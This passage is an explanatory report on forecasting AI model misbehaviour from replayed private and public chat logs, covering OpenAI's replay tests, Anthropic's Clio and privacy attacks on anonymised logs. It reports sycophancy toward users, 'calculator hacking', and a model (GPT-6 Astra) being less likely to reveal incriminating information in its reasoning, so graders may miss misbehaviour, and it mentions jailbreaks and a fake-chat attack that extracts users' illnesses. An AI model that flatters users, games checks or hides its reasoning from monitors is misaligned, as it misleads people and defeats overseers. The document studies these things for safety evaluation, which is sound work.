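Replaying conversations was more accurate than assuming no change from GPT-5.2 in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most want to know about these larger changes, but nobody can tell in advance which categories will have them. Williams and colleagues had also revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, though before they looked at the results.

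The method clearly beat OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of requests that had made earlier models misbehave. For the larger changes, replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the usual tests. OpenAI warns in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that error rates on those tests don't represent average traffic. Both sets of requests came from private conversations, so the result is evidence for the value of random sampling rather than of having private data.

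Most of the large errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live product, rather than from changes in what people asked. With a perfect set-up, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering might therefore improve the forecasts more than fresher prompts would.

Agents are harder to test this way. An agent's next step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation, and an untested model with access to real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to detect. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools, using a copy of the code as it was then and records of what the tools returned. A GPT-5.4 judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

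Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, so the graders may have missed some misbehaviour. The tasks came from OpenAI's own employees, so a developer with many programmers and few customers could run a similar test.

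### Summaries of Claude conversations

Anthropic's published analyses mostly concern conversations with models it has already released. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's tool of the same name, which finds patterns in these conversations without anyone reading them. In Project Lily, by contrast, contractors read ChatGPT users' messages. Clio uses a model to summarise each conversation, leaving out private details. It then groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few users, and has a model describe each remaining group. Another model removes any description that still contains private information. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the categories with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

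Clio led to changes in Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic used it to find and ban a coordinated network of accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, although no single conversation had broken its rules. Clio also showed that the classifiers that detect misuse flagged harmless CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how much the classifiers improved afterwards. For this safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts.

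*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach to study 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025. Claude selected the 308,210 that called for judgement and listed the values in its replies, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice. It had strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of these conversations, typically when the user wanted something harmful. This suggests that Claude usually behaved as Anthropic intended, but because Claude also did the labelling, it may be biased towards labelling its own replies as helpful.

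The exceptions, values such as "dominance" and "amorality", were more useful in practice because they pointed to possible jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). Most of these values appeared in about 0.01% of conversations. The researchers passed the possible jailbreaks to Anthropic's safety teams. They could not have found them before release, because their method needs conversations with the model under study.

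### From a fault in the logs to new training data

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an analysis that changed how the company trained a model. From a million conversations, Anthropic picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships. Users challenged Claude more often on relationships than on other subjects, and Claude was sycophantic twice as often when challenged (18% against 9%).

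Anthropic identified the ways people pushed back, such as supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and built synthetic conversations around them. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the constitution. Anthropic then tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which older models had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

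Anthropic doesn't claim that the new data caused the improvement, because much else had changed between the two models. Choosing conversations in which older models had failed may also favour a newer one, since some of those failures were probably due to chance. Still, this is a plausible way to use private conversations without training a model to flatter the people who wrote them. A developer without users could have made the same kind of synthetic data, but it would have had to guess where its model was sycophantic and what people said to provoke the sycophancy.

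### Public logs as a substitute

Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with three of OpenAI's models. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. If a fault's true rate were 10 per 100,000, errors of that size would give a forecast of about 4 or 24 per 100,000 from WildChat, and about 6 or 18 from private conversations.

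WildChat prompts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time. OpenAI's difficult private prompts predicted the right direction in 16 of 27 cases (59%), but for a narrower set of faults. Old public prompts chosen at random therefore seem to predict about as well as private prompts chosen for difficulty.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. When given WildChat messages, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, even though users had written those messages in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll already knew to look for this fault, so the result doesn't show that an outsider would have discovered it.

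The substitute worked much less well for six kinds of fault involving tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll found that the errors for these were about 37 times as large as for other faults. A few very large errors probably account for most of that figure, because the average error across all kinds of misalignment was only a factor of 3.6. WildChat is of little use for studying such tasks. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat also has many requests for image-generation prompts, while LMSYS-Chat-1M has more conversations that test a model's limits than Claude's traffic does.

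Newer public logs narrow the gap. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) uses SWE-Chat, which has about 6,000 conversations between programmers and coding agents, and a larger version of WildChat that runs into 2025. OpenAI's comparisons used the older WildChat, so we don't know how well the newer logs predict failures.

Companies also rarely show outside auditors a model's full reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be chance. A developer without users can replay WildChat with its own model before release and read all the reasoning, but it can't check its forecasts until people use the model.

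Real conversations may not be necessary for ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, then used GPT-5.4 to look for anything misaligned in the answers. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations, and the two almost matched for the 11 models that appeared in both (a correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure whether this means that ordinary chats reveal a tendency to dangerous behaviour, or that both methods mainly measure general quality.

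### What filtering leaves behind

Removing names and addresses doesn't make conversations anonymous. After such filtering, Pham and colleagues matched people's recent conversations to their older ones. With a method that wrongly matched 10% of strangers, they identified at least one conversation for up to 10% of WildChat users and for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers in SWE-Chat. Rewriting the messages to hide personal style barely helped. This attack needs older conversations tied to known people, which a chatbot company has. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports that a model could still infer a user's country and gender fairly accurately (scores of 0.86 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect) after filters had removed names and explicit self-descriptions. Clio's group summaries expose less, and Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the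 final summaries of 5,000 conversations. But in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz defeated the same protections on their own copy of Clio. An attacker who planted fake chats and knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract the person's illness from up to 65% of invented medical chats. The attack may need a very large number of fake chats on the real service, and outside auditors working for Anthropic failed to identify any users. Filtering reduces the risk, but companies still need users' permission and strict limits on access.

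### Whether testing is worth more than training

The number of private conversations a developer has matters more for finding rare failures than for training a reward model. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, a developer needs about $3/p$ conversations, where $p$ is the failure's rate. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations therefore requires about 30 million, far more than WildChat contains. OpenAI's method currently can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and more conversations alone would not fix this. A grader that raised a false alarm once in 10,000 replies would produce 3,000 false alarms in 30 million conversations, alongside about three real failures.

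Private conversations probably give a developer a larger advantage in testing than users' ratings give it in training, at least for making a model follow the developer's principles. A test needs only the users' requests, and a grader judges the model's answers by the developer's standard. Private conversations are modestly better than public logs for testing ordinary chat, and their advantage is larger for rare failures and work with tools. A developer also can't use public logs to measure how often its released model fails.

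Hardly any outside evidence supports this judgement. OpenAI made the direct comparisons of public with private prompts using its own models and grader, and nobody else can check the rates after release. WildChat's conversations were with ChatGPT, so they may also predict failures in OpenAI's models better than in other companies'. Annamalai and colleagues report that Anthropic began a pilot in August 2026 that lets external researchers study Claude conversations through Clio. The pilot could provide some independent evidence about Claude's failures, but Clio's summaries can't serve as prompts for testing another model.
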